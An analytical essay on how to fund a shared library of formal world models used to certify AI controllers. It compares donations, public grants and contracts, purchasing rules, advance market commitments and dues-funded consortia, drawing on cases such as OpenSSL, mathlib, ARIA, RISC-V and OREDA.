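Companies contribute a great deal to open-source software. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey estimating that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year, mostly as employees' working time. That exceeds the $4.15 billion it would cost to rewrite the widely used packages once. The two figures cover different sets of software, but the comparison makes it hard to argue that firms pay almost nothing. In the earlier surveys that Maurer and Scotchmer review, about half of all contributors had direct or indirect company support, and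 those whose employers paid them for the work spent nearly twice as many hours on it as volunteers did.

However, a firm that contributes its employees' time usually chooses what they work on. OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts much of the web's traffic, shows how this can leave important work undone. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read the memory of servers running OpenSSL and sometimes steal their secret keys. The flaw had been in the published code for two years. Steve Marquess, who ran the project's foundation, wrote that month that the foundation usually received about $2,000 a year in donations. Its income had never reached $1 million in a year, and most of it came from contracts for work the clients themselves needed.

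In the week after the disclosure, donors sent about $9,000, mostly in small sums. Within weeks, the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, to which about a dozen technology companies each pledged $100,000 a year for three years. The initiative paid for two developers to work on OpenSSL full time. These companies had benefited from OpenSSL for years and could have afforded to fund its maintenance before 2014, but it took a public failure to make them do so.

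A formal model library might not produce a warning as clear as Heartbleed. Anyone could test the code that contained Heartbleed, but a grid model can omit a rare kind of failure for years before it happens on the real grid.

### Gifts to Lean and mathlib

Lean is a programming language and proof checker, and mathlib is a library of mathematics that volunteers have built in it. Mathlib is a closer comparison to a library of world models than OpenSSL is, because its users also build on machine-checked proofs. But a theorem does not have to match a physical system such as a power station, so mathlib has no equivalent of the cost of validating a model.

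Donors have given generously to both. The table lists some of the larger commitments.

| Donor | Amount | What the money pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Charles Hoskinson, 2021 | $20m | A centre for Lean at Carnegie Mellon University |
| Simons Foundation International, 2023 | $5m | The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), which develops Lean |
| XTX Markets, from December 2024 | $18m | The AI for Math Fund's first 29 projects |
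| Alex Gerko, 2025 | $10m | $5m for the Lean FRO and $5m for mathlib |
| Simons Foundation, Anthropic and OpenAI, October 2026 | $15m | Workshops, conferences and shared standards, with access to AI models and computing |

The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes the first two gifts. Gerko founded the trading firm XTX Markets. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*, his gift to the Lean FRO will make Lean easier to use and connect formal proofs better with ordinary mathematical writing. The gift to mathlib will expand the mathematics it covers and add features, including definitions useful for programming. It also pays for a new organisation, the Mathlib Initiative, which Renaissance Philanthropy is hosting.

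The AI for Math Fund's stated purpose closely matches the underfunding argument. In a press release by one grantee, the Human Computation Institute, the fund says it supports work that would benefit mathematics as a whole but that no single university or company laboratory has enough reason to take on. Its projects include open-source tools, datasets for training AI models and work to make tools easier to use. A fund has an interest in describing its projects as neglected, but the 280 applications it received show that there was demand for its money, and XTX Markets doubled its original $9 million.

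In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each committed $5 million to the mathematics community, but this does not pay for library upkeep. NDTV (2026) reports that the Simons Foundation will award the money for workshops and other events where mathematicians can assess AI-assisted results, learn to use new tools and agree on standards. Part of Anthropic's share is computing and access to its Claude models rather than cash.

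All these commitments are gifts, so they depend on what interests the donors, whereas income from users can grow as more firms rely on a library. Gerko and his firm gave $28 million of the $53 million in the first four rows, so one donor changing his mind could make a large difference.

AI companies are closer to being users, because some of their systems write proofs in Lean. OpenAI says its money will help mathematicians examine and build on AI-produced results, including its own. It is probably funding something that raises the value of its own product, which supports the optimists' theory. But the money is for discussion of OpenAI's results, and mathlib will still need money for its own review.

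### When AI agents use the software

AI agents may weaken some of the rewards that open source has relied on. Koren and colleagues study the effects of a form of vibe coding in which an agent chooses and assembles open-source packages for a user, who may never look at them.

In their model, a developer first pays to build a package without knowing how good it will be. The developer then publishes it if the reward from users covers the cost of packaging, documenting and maintaining it. The reward comes from users who deal with the project directly, for example by reading its documentation, reporting bugs or buying a paid version. Users who go through an agent bring the developer nothing. If the reward per user was originally π, and a share s of users now goes through agents, it falls to

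π(1 − s)

AI also makes new software cheaper to write, which encourages developers, but in the model this effect is much too small to offset the fall in their reward. If 70 per cent of users go through agents, the cost of development falls by about 12 per cent and the reward per user falls by 70 per cent. The number of developers would drop if the reward fell by more than about 11 per cent.

Koren and colleagues' formulas, at their preferred parameter values, imply that 70 per cent fewer packages would be available. Users would be 36 to 43 per cent worse off, even though agents would make each package easier to use.

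These results depend on the assumption that developers earn rewards only from direct contact with users. If professional developers use agents but everyone else still deals with projects directly, the model predicts more development and better software. Projects can also survive heavy use by agents if at least 84 per cent of their income comes from sources that do not depend on how people use the software, such as grants and company contracts. The numbers are uncertain because the value for how easily users switch between packages comes from a study of video games, and the model leaves out teamwork.

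Some evidence for the mechanism comes from a single project, Tailwind CSS, a free tool for designing web pages. Its creator reported in 2026 that traffic to its documentation had fallen by about 40 per cent since early 2023 and that revenue had fallen by nearly 80 per cent, although more people were using the tool than ever. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on the practice, adopts the model as its theoretical framing, so it is not independent support.

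The main reply to the model is that many developers already earn a salary for this work, which does not depend on visits to a website. Koren and colleagues accept that company and foundation money is substantial, but they think it falls well short of 84 per cent in many projects. They suggest that AI platforms share subscription revenue with maintainers according to which packages the agents load. The platforms can already identify those packages, so this would charge for use while keeping the code open.

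A formal model library would probably not rely on website traffic for income, so the model's figures don't carry over directly. But the library would rely on users to report errors. If an agent selects the generator model and finds the proof, the firm's engineers may never read the model closely enough to notice errors in it.

### New work and upkeep

So far, new and visible work seems to have attracted money more readily than upkeep, although upkeep costs more. Maurer and Scotchmer cite an estimate that testing, debugging and maintenance account for 82 per cent of the cost of software. Upkeep also does less for a contributor's career. Apache had one rank open to people who only found bugs, and reaching it had no measurable effect on their salaries.

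Many people report bugs anyway. Among those who did so for Apache, 87 per cent submitted only one report, which suggests that the project benefited from a very large number of people who each helped once. A formal model library used by a few dozen firms could not count on so many contributors.

Donors to mathlib also seem to prefer new work. Renaissance Philanthropy describes Gerko's gift as funding more mathematics and more features, and does not mention reviewing or repairing what mathlib already contains. The Mathlib Initiative may still spend some of the gift on review and repair, since that work overlaps with adding new material and a staffed organisation can do both.

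Lean is a partial exception. Leonardo de Moura, who created it, says it was a research project until its growing community began to expect a better product. He says of the donations that made the better product possible, "Without this money, it would be impossible to run." So donors will sometimes pay for less glamorous work, but these donors did so after Lean had become prominent, and for a limited time. The Lean FRO began in 2023 with a five-year term, after which it will close and a non-profit foundation, which will need its own income, will take over.

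## The case for public money

A government can fund the library without persuading anyone to contribute, because taxpayers cannot opt out. In the twenty-firm example, a tax that raised £21 million a year would pay for the best level of spending, and no small firm could save money by leaving. The government would also not need to charge for access, so the library would be open to start-ups and to researchers who might find mistakes in the models.

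The most persuasive argument for public money is that the library also benefits people who never use it. If a certified controller prevents a blackout, most of the gain goes to households, hospitals and shops, and the twenty firms ignore that gain when they decide what to spend. Samuelson's condition adds up the benefits to everyone, including these people. Suppose they gain 11 ln(1 + G) million pounds a year, half as much as the firms do together. The values of v then sum to 33 instead of 22, and the best level of spending rises from £21 million to £32 million. A consortium of all twenty firms, each paying its share, would still spend only £21 million unless customers or courts made the firms take the public's losses into account.

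Taxes discourage some work and investment, so raising a pound of tax costs the economy more than a pound. If it costs £1.20, spending should stop where the last pound brings £1.20 of benefit. This lowers the best level of spending from £32 million to £26.5 million, which is still far above the £2 million that the firms would spend if each decided alone.

### Four ways to pay

A government can support the library in several ways, which differ in what the government pays for and who bears the loss when the work fails.

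| Instrument | What the government pays for | If the work fails |
|---|---|---|
| Research grant | An attempt to solve a problem | The government has usually paid already |
| Maintenance contract | Agreed tasks on something people already use | The government withholds the remaining instalments |
| Purchasing rule | Products it would have bought anyway, on condition that they are open | The government buys from another supplier |
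| Advance market commitment | A result that it defined beforehand | The government pays nothing |

A grant can pay for developing a modelling language that nobody yet knows how to design. A maintenance contract only works for something that already exists, and a purchasing rule only works if there are suppliers who can meet it.

### Grants and ARIA's change of plan

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, with a budget of £59 million, is the largest test so far of public funding for this kind of work. Its programme page lists 22 projects on the theory of world models and specifications, seven of which have closed. ARIA could hardly have bought this research under an ordinary contract, because neither side could have described the finished product in advance.

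Grants also let a funder change direction. In 2025, ARIA invited bids, due by 1 October, for a single £18 million grant to develop the machine learning that the programme would need. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, explains why it then abandoned the competition. David Dalrymple, who ran the programme, said that leading AI models had improved faster than he expected. He now thought that many of the capabilities ARIA had planned to fund would soon appear without its help, and that it would probably have rejected every applicant. ARIA moved the £18 million, about 31 per cent of the programme's budget, to the tools for writing, storing and checking models.

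The underfunding argument supports this decision. AI companies were already spending heavily on better models, whereas few firms had a reason to pay for a shared modelling language. The decision does show how quickly a public funder's plans can go out of date, but a funder bound to the original plan would have done worse.

The programme's aims changed too. Dalrymple originally designed the tools for proving that AI systems control physical equipment safely, but he now wanted them to cover software and hardware too, with a formally verified firewall as his leading example. Ammann makes cybersecurity the first area of application, and ARIA's latest call for proposals, which opened on 4 September 2026, is for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Teams will work in eight-week cycles while a partner organisation tries to break what they build. A proof about a firewall requires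 assumptions about attackers and networks, but it doesn't require a model of a generator or a refrigerated lorry. More public money for the tools therefore does not guarantee more models of the physical world.

Licensing raises a similar problem. ARIA makes open licences the default only for the tools, and Ammann says that applications may include proprietary or sensitive parts. Teams working on applications are also the most likely to build detailed models of a particular grid or supply chain. Taxpayers could therefore end up funding an open language and closed models written in it. To get a public library, a funder would have to ask for open licences on the reusable models as well, and accept that some companies might then refuse to take part.

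### Contracts for maintenance

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency pays maintainers to keep up open-source software. Interoperable Europe, a European Commission portal on digital public services, reports that the agency's Sovereign Tech Fund has provided over €24.6 million to more than 60 open-source projects since 2022, an average of about €400,000 each. The fund operates under German procurement law and pays maintainers as they reach milestones listed in their contracts. The smallest contracts are worth €50,000. The largest have been worth about €1 million, more than enough to cover the £500,000 review of the generator model in the earlier example.

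This approach pays for the upkeep that private funders tend to neglect. But the figures cover only spending, and what it achieved is harder to know. A good evaluation would compare the funded projects with similar ones the agency turned down, and check whether the funded projects' maintainers fixed faults sooner and stayed longer.

Milestones may also work less well for reviewing models than for repairing software. An official can see whether a maintainer has fixed a known fault or released a new version. When a reviewer reports that a generator model looks sound, the official can't easily tell how long the reviewer spent on it. Hiring two reviewers to work separately would let the agency compare their findings, but it would double the price.

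Campaigners want a similar fund for the whole European Union. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site that hosts much of the world's open-source code, commissioned a study of the idea. GitHub's *We need a European Sovereign Tech Fund* describes two possible designs: a central EU institution, or a group of member states that puts in the first money and applies for more from the EU budget. Neowin's *Europe considers a massive fund to fix open source software's silent crisis* reports a proposed minimum of €350 million from the next long-term EU budget. GitHub admitted that even this amount would not meet the need, but hoped it would attract money from companies and national governments. OpenForum Europe published its *Public Letter* (2026) in May, asking the European Commission to create the fund.

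The European Commission went part of the way the following month. Its *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) promises an "Open Source Maintenance Instrument" for essential components and a list of the software on which the EU most depends. The Commission concedes that the €800 million the EU had allocated to open source in its current budget lacked "strategic focus on long-term sustainability". It's not clear how much the new instrument will receive. *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026), by the free-software campaign group FSFE, puts the total for all the strategy's measures at €2 billion over seven years. According to TechRadar's *Digital sovereignty has become Europe's top priority*, that figure is the Commission's estimate of the public and private investment needed, so governments may supply only part of it.

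A formal model library might not qualify for this money when it most needs it. The Commission plans to measure the instrument partly by the share of software on its list that receives support, and a new library with six users would probably not be on that list. Research grants pay for a library before anyone uses it, and maintenance contracts become available once many people depend on it. A library with only a few serious users could therefore have no public funder.

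The EU's support for eDelivery, a set of shared specifications and software for exchanging data between organisations, is closer to what a young library would need. Biometric Update's *EU points to eDelivery as model for open-source sovereignty push* reports that the Commission has committed €2 million a year for 2026 and 2027 to cover the specifications, software maintenance and tests that other suppliers' products conform. A model library would need similar work and a similar amount of money. However, public bodies use eDelivery themselves, for example to send health messages and court documents, so they have a direct interest in keeping it going. A publicly owned grid operator might have the same interest in a grid model.

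### France's purchasing rule

Governments can also support open models through what they buy. In a September 2012 circular, the French prime minister told government departments to consider open-source software whenever they bought new technology or made major changes to existing applications. The aim was to save money, and the circular set no target for contributions to open source.

Nagle (2019), in *Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness*, used records from GitHub to find out whether French people contributed more afterwards. He compared the change in France with the change in 20 other European countries over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences:

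effect = (France after − France before) − (others after − others before)

This removes the effect of anything that influenced all the countries equally, such as the growing popularity of GitHub. Nagle also built a "synthetic France", a weighted mixture of other countries that closely matched France before the circular, when the two averaged 20,656 and 20,659 contributions a month. After the circular, the real France was ahead in most months.

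Nagle estimates that the rule led to at least 49,659 extra contributions a month, or nearly 600,000 a year. He also estimates that it brought in between 67 and 245 new contributors a month. Contributions rose at roughly the same pace during and outside working hours, so the response probably did not come only from employees working for their firms. He puts the cost of replacing the extra code at about $20 million a year, on the cautious assumption that each contribution was one line long.

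Italy passed a similar law one month before France, but officials largely ignored it, and Nagle finds no measurable effect there. This makes it less likely that a general trend produced both the French rule and the rise in contributions. It also suggests that a purchasing rule achieves little unless somebody enforces it.

The evidence still comes from one country and one rule, and about half of GitHub's users do not give a location. Contribution counts are also a poor measure of quality. Nagle reports that the rule increased the number of new technology firms in France by 9 to 18 per cent a year, which seems large for a circular about government software. In 2013 the French government launched La French Tech, a separate campaign to promote start-ups, and the comparison with Italy can't separate the campaign's effects from the rule's.

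The finding about contributions is more believable, but it may not apply well to world models. Almost every government department buys software, and large numbers of programmers could improve the software that French departments chose. But few public bodies buy AI controllers, and few engineers can write a sound model of a generator. A rule that required suppliers to certify their controllers against open models would increase demand for those models, but suppliers could comply just by downloading existing ones. The rule would therefore need to come with money for review or a duty to report errors.

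### A promise to buy a result

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that does not exist yet if it meets requirements the buyer sets now. In the best-known example, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion in 2009 to buying vaccines against pneumococcal disease for poor countries. Manufacturers that accepted a long-term price ceiling of $3.50 a dose received an extra payment on early doses. Companies supplied the vaccines in large quantities, but they had already been developing them for years, so it is hard to tell how much the promise sped up the process.

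A government could make a similar promise for a model of a generator. Suppose that building one costs a firm c, that it has a chance q of passing an independent test, and that a successful model is worth b to the firm itself. The firm will try only if the payment R is large enough that

q(R + b) > c

If a model costs £3 million to build, has an even chance of success and brings the firm a private benefit of £1 million if it succeeds, the payment must exceed £5 million. This is more than the cost because the firm bears the risk of failure. In return, the government does not need to know which firm is most likely to succeed, and it pays nothing if they all fail.

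The government does need to write a good test, which is difficult for a world model. A model that allows a generator to do anything is sound, since no measurement could contradict it, but it is useless because nobody could prove any controller safe against it. The test would have to reward precision as well as soundness, perhaps by requiring that at least one working controller can earn a certificate against the model. Rare failures are also hard to test for, since a year of measurements may not contain any. The government could spread the payment over ten years and stop paying if new measurements contradicted the model. That would give the builder a reason to maintain the model, although a small firm might not be able to wait so long for its money.

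The promise must also be hard for a later government to withdraw. ARIA was free to abandon its £18 million competition, and the public probably gained when it did, but firms would not spend £3 million pursuing a payment that could be cancelled in the same way. An advance market commitment gives up this flexibility, so it suits a component that will clearly still be useful in ten years.

### When public money replaces private money

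Public money can lead firms to spend less of their own, an effect known as crowding out. The economists Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian analysed it in 1986. In the twenty-firm example, the large firm wants total spending on the library to reach £2 million and doesn't mind who pays. If the government spends part of that, the firm cuts its own spending by the same amount.

| Public money per year | Large firm's spending | Total |
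|---|---|---|
| £0 | £2m | £2m |
| £1m | £1m | £2m |
| £2m | £0 | £2m |
| £10m | £0 | £10m |
| £21m | £0 | £21m |

The first £2 million of public money adds nothing to the library. It only saves the large firm £2 million, raising that firm's net gain from £1.30 million to £3.30 million before any tax. Each public pound after that adds a full pound to the library. A programme of £2 million or less could therefore be the worst choice, because it would cost taxpayers money without enlarging the library.

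Public money crowds out less private spending under other assumptions. The logarithmic formula implies that a firm wants the same amount of library however rich it is. If richer firms want more, Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's analysis implies that total spending rises when the government taxes people who were contributing nothing. Total spending stays the same when the government taxes only contributors and takes no more from each than it was already giving. Firms that contribute to gain influence or attract staff also have less reason to stop when public money arrives, because government spending gives them neither.

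One way to keep the large firm paying is to match its contributions. If the government pays a share s of every pound spent on the library, another pound costs the firm only 1 − s, so the firm goes on spending until

3/(1 + G) = 1 − s

To reach £21 million, s must be about 86 per cent, which means the government adds £6.33 to each pound from the large firm. The government then pays £18.1 million and saves the £2.9 million that the firm pays. But the firm would choose how to spend the whole £21 million, and it could direct the money towards models that favoured its own controller. The government would do better to match only spending that independent reviewers had approved.

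Public funders can also limit crowding out by paying for work that firms neglect. OpenSSL's foundation received so little in donations before Heartbleed that a public contract for general upkeep would have displaced hardly any private giving. The same may be true of reviewing shared models. Crowding out is a stronger objection to public grants for new components, which the largest users might have built for themselves.

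### After the programme ends

ARIA's programme is due to end in late 2027. One of the open questions Ammann lists is how to "steward an open-source commons" afterwards, by which she means maintenance, documentation, standards, governance and a community of contributors. By May 2026, ARIA had allocated all the money for the tools. Its latest call is for security software, and its programme page does not name an organisation that will look after the tools from 2028.

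Temporary funding can do lasting good, because an open licence lets other people continue the work. Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will use the tools to train their systems in formal reasoning, which might give the companies a reason to support the tools. But the world models would still go out of date unless somebody paid for updates.

ARIA could in theory have set up an endowment. At a return of 3 per cent above inflation, paying out £1 million a year indefinitely would require about £33 million, more than half of the programme's budget. A cheaper option is for a permanent agency to take over and pay for maintenance through contracts. The German agency supports projects in other countries, so ARIA's tools might qualify once enough European users relied on them. But such contracts have to be renewed, and governments cut budgets. A library would be safer with support from several public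 agencies and a group of firms than with a single funder.

### Choosing what to fund

Officials may not know which models are needed. ARIA employs specialists, but the pace of AI progress still surprised its programme director. An official choosing between a better demand model and a first battery model would have to ask the firms, which have a reason to exaggerate their need when somebody else is paying.

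The Sovereign Tech Agency, which is running a pilot of a European fund, is trying to gather better information for the EU. Its *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Survey*, open until 30 November 2026, asks developers and other interested people to name up to three important projects and explain why they matter. The limit makes people choose, but well-known projects may still be named most often simply because more people have heard of them. The Commission plans to use the lists of components that software makers compile under EU law, which are harder to manipulate.

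A formal model library would produce an unusually good version of such a list, because anyone who can inspect the proof behind a certificate can see which components it uses. A funder could count how many accepted certificates rely on the generator model and review it more thoroughly if many do. The count would not show which components are missing, such as a battery model, because no certificate can rely on a model that does not exist. To find those, the funder could invite firms to request new models and ask them to pay a small part of the cost, which would discourage requests that are not serious.

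### Free-riding between countries

When one country pays for an open library, firms everywhere can use it. Nagle raises this worry about France, because every other country could use the extra French code for free. Governments can therefore underfund the library for the same reason firms do. If a quarter of the benefits in the twenty-firm example went to British firms, and the British government counted only those, it would spend until 5.5/(1 + G) = 1. Total spending would reach £4.5 million, compared with £21 million if it counted everyone's gains.

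Countries do benefit from what they fund. Engineers who write the models learn skills that stay in the country, and local firms can influence the design. Nagle's estimates for France include a rise of 6.6 to 14 per cent a year in technology employment, although this figure is open to the same doubts as the one for new firms. A government might also decide that safer power grids at home justify the cost, whoever else benefits.

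Countries can also share the cost. In October 2025, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands launched the Digital Commons EDIC, a legal body through which European states can fund shared software. NGI Commons' *Digital Commons EDIC takes shape with more countries, director and first projects* (2026) reports that the EDIC is developing the pilot of the European fund with the German agency. By Olson's reasoning, countries should find it easier to agree than firms do, because there are far fewer of them.

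The European plans rest largely on a wish to depend less on foreign technology, which could lead countries to work separately as well as together. The Commission wants Europe to be able to "fork" important projects, or continue them as separate versions. If Britain, the EU and the United States each maintained a separate generator model, they would split the few expert reviewers among three versions. However, an error in one independent version might not appear in the others. A second version could be worth paying for when a generator model is used to protect a whole continent's grid, but most components would probably be safer with one version and more reviewers.

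## The case for a consortium funded by members' dues

Firms can also fund the library themselves through a consortium whose members pay annual dues. Firms that don't pay lose access to some or all of the library's services, and that threat keeps members paying, much as the law keeps taxpayers paying. But unlike a government, which can open the library to everyone, a consortium has to decide whom to admit.

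### Buchanan's theory of clubs

The economist James Buchanan explained how a group should make this decision in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965). He wanted a theory for goods between purely private ones, such as bread eaten by a single household, and the purely public ones that Samuelson had analysed. Essential Scholars' *Clubs and Externalities* (2023) quotes his view that few goods, if any, "satisfy the conditions of extreme collectiveness". In a typical case, several families share a swimming pool. Each pays less than it would for its own pool, but eventually the pool is so full that another family would spoil it for the rest.

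The members have to choose the size of the pool and the size of the club together, because each depends on the other. Let b(G, n) be one member's annual benefit when the club spends G and has n members. If identical members split the cost equally, each gains

b(G, n) − G/n

The club should spend until another pound brings its members one pound of benefit between them, which is Samuelson's condition applied to members only. It should admit new members until

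cost of crowding to each member = G/n²

The right-hand side is roughly what each existing member saves when one more joins. Multiplying both sides by n shows that the consortium should admit a newcomer whose dues at least cover the total harm it causes existing members.

Firms can use the text of the models without crowding each other, so the left-hand side is zero and the right-hand side is always above zero. Every new member therefore makes the others better off, and the club should grow until no more firms want to join.

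Fraser and Hollander, in *On Membership in Clubs*, describe club goods as "prone to congestion", a description that fits the library's review queue much better than its text. Suppose the library costs £21 million a year, split equally among members, and each new member submits enough models to cost every other member £20,000 a year in delays. The club should then stop at 32 members, because a thirty-third would pay £636,000 in dues but cost the others £640,000. If the club hired enough reviewers to halve the delays, it would have room for at least 46.

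The consortium can set different rules for different uses of the library. It could give members priority in the queue, or charge a fee for each submission, and still let the thirty-third firm download the models.

### Dues for twenty firms

In the twenty-firm example, equal dues of £1.05 million a year would fund the best level of spending, £21 million a year, and leave every firm better off.

| Net benefit per year | Each firm decides alone | Equal dues |
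|---|---|---|
| Small firm | £1.10m | £2.04m |
| Large firm | £1.30m | £8.22m |

Whether the firms keep paying dues depends on whether those that leave can still use the library. A small firm saves £1.05 million by quitting. If the library stays open to leavers, the firm loses only about £0.05 million in benefit, so it still does better by quitting. It stays if the consortium shuts leavers out, because quitting would then lose it £3.09 million in benefit.

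A consortium can't take back files that a firm has already copied, and hiding the models might make certificates harder to trust. It could instead publish the models and still collect dues if firms place enough value on members-only services, such as early updates and attestations. A small firm will stay if these services provide at least a third of its benefit from the library.

### The firms that exclusion turns away

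Suppose ten smaller firms, each with v = 0.3, also want to use the library. Each would gain £0.93 million a year, less than the dues of £1.05 million, so all ten refuse to join. If the consortium shuts them out completely, they lose £9.3 million a year between them, although serving them would have cost almost nothing. If it withholds only the third of the benefit that keeps members paying, the loss falls to about £3.1 million.

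Dues would fall if more firms joined. With thirty members, each would pay £0.70 million, and all ten newcomers would gain. But a firm that joined alone would pay £1 million, and two joining together would pay £0.95 million each, which is still too much. At least three would have to join at once for it to be worthwhile, so each may wait for the others.

Charging the smaller firms less is easier. If each of the ten newcomers pays £300,000 and the original members pay what they did before, spending rises to £24 million, which is also the best level for thirty firms. Each newcomer gains £0.67 million after dues. The net gain rises from £2.04 million to £2.17 million for each original small member, and from £8.22 million to £8.61 million for the large firm.

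Tiered dues can also settle arguments about the budget. Under equal dues, the nineteen small firms would vote to spend £19 million, while the large firm would want to spend £59 million because it would pay a twentieth of every pound. If each firm's share of the cost matched its share of the benefit, all twenty would choose £21 million. *Retrospectives*, an article on Buchanan in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, argues that he developed his theory of clubs partly to make such individual prices possible.

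However, firms then have a reason to understate how much they use the library. An original small firm that posed as a newcomer would save £750,000 in dues and lose about £30,000 in benefit. The threat to exclude firms that leave doesn't prevent this, because the firm hasn't left. If all nineteen original small firms did this, spending would fall from £24 million to £9.75 million.

Consortia tend to base dues on something they can check. RISC-V International, a processor consortium, bases them on a company's number of employees, including those of its subsidiaries. IOGP's *Membership fees* describes a scheme for oil and gas producers in which four groups of companies pay in the ratio 10 : 6 : 3 : 1. Associate members pay half their group's rate because they have no vote.

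Firms can't easily hide their size, but size is a crude guide to what they gain from the library. A twenty-person company that sells only grid controllers may depend on it more than a manufacturer with 10,000 staff. Dues based on the number of certificates would be fairer, but they would discourage firms from certifying minor systems. The consortium could instead send updates to the cheapest tier six months late. That would give companies with live controllers a reason to pay for a higher tier, but firms that really are small would get a worse library than they could have had for the same cost.

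### An open model of a processor

RISC-V is a free standard for the instructions a computer processor carries out. RISC-V International's *Formal Specification of the RISC-V ISA* is a mathematical model of those instructions, written in a language called Sail. It defines how a processor decodes each instruction and what the instruction does. Engineers can translate it into Lean and two other proof systems and use it to prove facts about programs. It is therefore much closer to a component of a formal model library than ordinary open-source software is.

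Anyone can copy the Sail model under a permissive licence, whether or not they belong to the consortium. RISC-V International's *Benefits of Membership* lists these dues:

| Member | Dues per year |
|---|---|
| Premier, with seats on the board and the technical committee | $250,000 |
| Premier, with a seat on the technical committee only | $100,000 |
| Strategic, depending on number of employees | $5,000 to $35,000 |
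| Start-up with fewer than 10 employees and less than two years old | $2,000 |
| University or non-profit | Free |

RISC-V International gives away the model and charges for things it can withhold. Companies that pay may use the RISC-V trademark commercially, and they get votes, publicity and training. In May 2026, it also listed commercial use of the label "RISC-V Compatible" among the paid benefits. The label is similar to an attestation, because customers care whether a chip will run their software.

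Jeff Scheel told the consortium's technical committee in December 2025 that contributors to the model had completed 17 new extensions (optional sets of instructions) that year and cut the backlog of proposed changes from 57 to 27. The consortium had added a contractor for 2025, and Scheel thought the balance of paid staff and volunteers had sped up the work. But RISC-V International's *2025-12-03 TSC Meeting* (2025) also records that large parts of the model, including those for debugging and for running several operating systems at once, were still incomplete.

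The consortium can also make people who want something new provide the model for it. A 2023 entry in RISC-V International's project tracker shows that one proposed extension needed support in the Sail model before the consortium would freeze the extension's design. A consortium running a formal model library could likewise refuse to attest a world model with a new type of battery until somebody had contributed a component for that battery.

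This case is limited as a precedent for two reasons. Public research funders in Britain, the United States and the European Union paid for much of the original work, so members' dues have supported an existing model rather than paid to create one. The Sail model also doesn't need the kind of validation a grid model does, because chips are required to match the standard, whereas a grid model has to match how real generators behave.

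### Earthquake models with voting sponsors

Earthquake models have to match the physical world. The Global Earthquake Model (GEM) Foundation is a non-profit founded in 2009 after an initiative by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. It publishes open data and OpenQuake, free software for calculating earthquake hazard and risk.

Governments and companies pay annual fees to sponsor the GEM Foundation, and governing sponsors get a vote on its board. Non-sponsors can still download OpenQuake, so the fee mostly buys influence and contacts. The foundation says Zurich, Munich Re and Hannover Re have all supported its work. These companies insure buildings or other insurers against earthquakes, so they have a business interest in better estimates of the risk.

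Companies that sell rival models have also paid, which is more surprising. PropertyCasualty360's *AIR Sponsors Global Earthquake Model Project* (2009) reports that AIR Worldwide, which sells catastrophe models, contributed money and scientific work. RMS, another seller, became a sponsor in 2022 along with the insurer Allianz, according to UNDRR's *Global Earthquake Model (GEM)*. An AIR executive said that many developing countries had little or no insurance. Open models for those countries would have cost AIR few sales, which may explain why it helped. A seller of private grid models would have less reason to fund open ones for the same grid.

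The foundation's history is evidence that a consortium can last while keeping its models open. It is weaker evidence that voluntary sponsors will pay enough, because nobody knows how much better the models would be with twice the funding.

### Shared failure records in the oil industry

The clearest example of exclusion is OREDA (Offshore and Onshore Reliability Data), an oil and gas databank. It began in 1981, when Norway's petroleum regulator wanted records of how often safety equipment failed, and a group of oil companies has run it since 1983. It now covers gas turbines, pumps, electric generators and other equipment. JPT's *DNV GL Digital Platform Offers 40 Years Reliability Data* gives its size as 43,000 failure records and 80,000 maintenance records from almost 300 installations. Estimating how often the machines in a generator model fail would require data like these.

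Members contribute mainly data. Each company must collect records on its own equipment to an agreed standard and pay what OREDA calls a "nominal" annual fee. A project manager checks the records, and the consortium pools them without the companies' names. Full members can search all the records. According to OREDA's *Offshore & onshore reliability data*, anyone else can subscribe to a smaller selection for £305 a year, or £505 for data on equipment both above and below the sea.

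In 2014, the oil company Total nearly lost its membership in OREDA, according to *Offshore & Onshore Reliability Data (OREDA) Collection* (Clavé, 2017), an account by one of Total's reliability specialists. Another member, Statoil, had supplied data on Total's behalf in the previous three-year phase. Total had to make up for that data and provide its own share for 2015 to 2017, or it would have to leave and lose access to the data from both phases.

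Total's managers asked for enough data to cover at least six years of the company's obligations. The team collected records on 36 large machines and about 100 sets of subsea wellhead valves, enough for twelve years. Total had reason to value its membership because the databank was its main source of data for several kinds of safety and production study. This account covers one company and comes from a man who was also deputy chairman of the consortium's steering committee, but the threat of exclusion worked much as it does in the twenty-firm example.

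It also affected the kind of data Total supplied. To finish in time, the team concentrated on a few types of equipment and worked with the subsidiaries that were best at maintenance and reporting. Good reporting makes the records more accurate, but well-maintained machines probably fail less often than average. A generator model based on these records could understate the risk of failure, so a library that accepts data as dues would need to check which sites the data came from.

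The consortium has lasted more than forty years, and its work became the basis for an international standard on recording equipment failures. It has stayed small, with between seven and eleven members in every phase up to 2020. Clavé (2022), in *Offshore & onshore REliability DAta (OREDA®)*, lists seven. The condition for goods that can be shared without crowding would suggest admitting many more, but full members must have their own equipment to collect data from. A start-up that writes grid controllers, with no such equipment, would not qualify for full membership of a similar body.

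According to OREDA, firms that leave must go ten years without access before they may use data they extracted. A formal model library could not safely copy that rule, because the owner of a controller running on a real grid must be able to show the evidence behind its certificate, even after the owner stops paying dues.

### Who steers the models

Members who pay for the models may shape them to suit themselves. If one company tries to leave a failure out of the generator model, competitors whose controllers handle that failure well have a reason to object. Distortions that benefit every member are harder to prevent. All sellers of controllers would get certificates more easily if the model made generators look more reliable than they are, and giving each seller an equal vote would not stop them from building it that way.

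Consortia have tried several safeguards for smaller members. RISC-V International lets universities and non-profits, which join for free as community members, elect two directors and one member of the technical committee. Strategic members elect three directors and two committee members. These seats give smaller members a voice, but each premier member can name its own committee member. Of the thirty voters listed for the committee's December 2025 meeting, only three represented strategic or community members.

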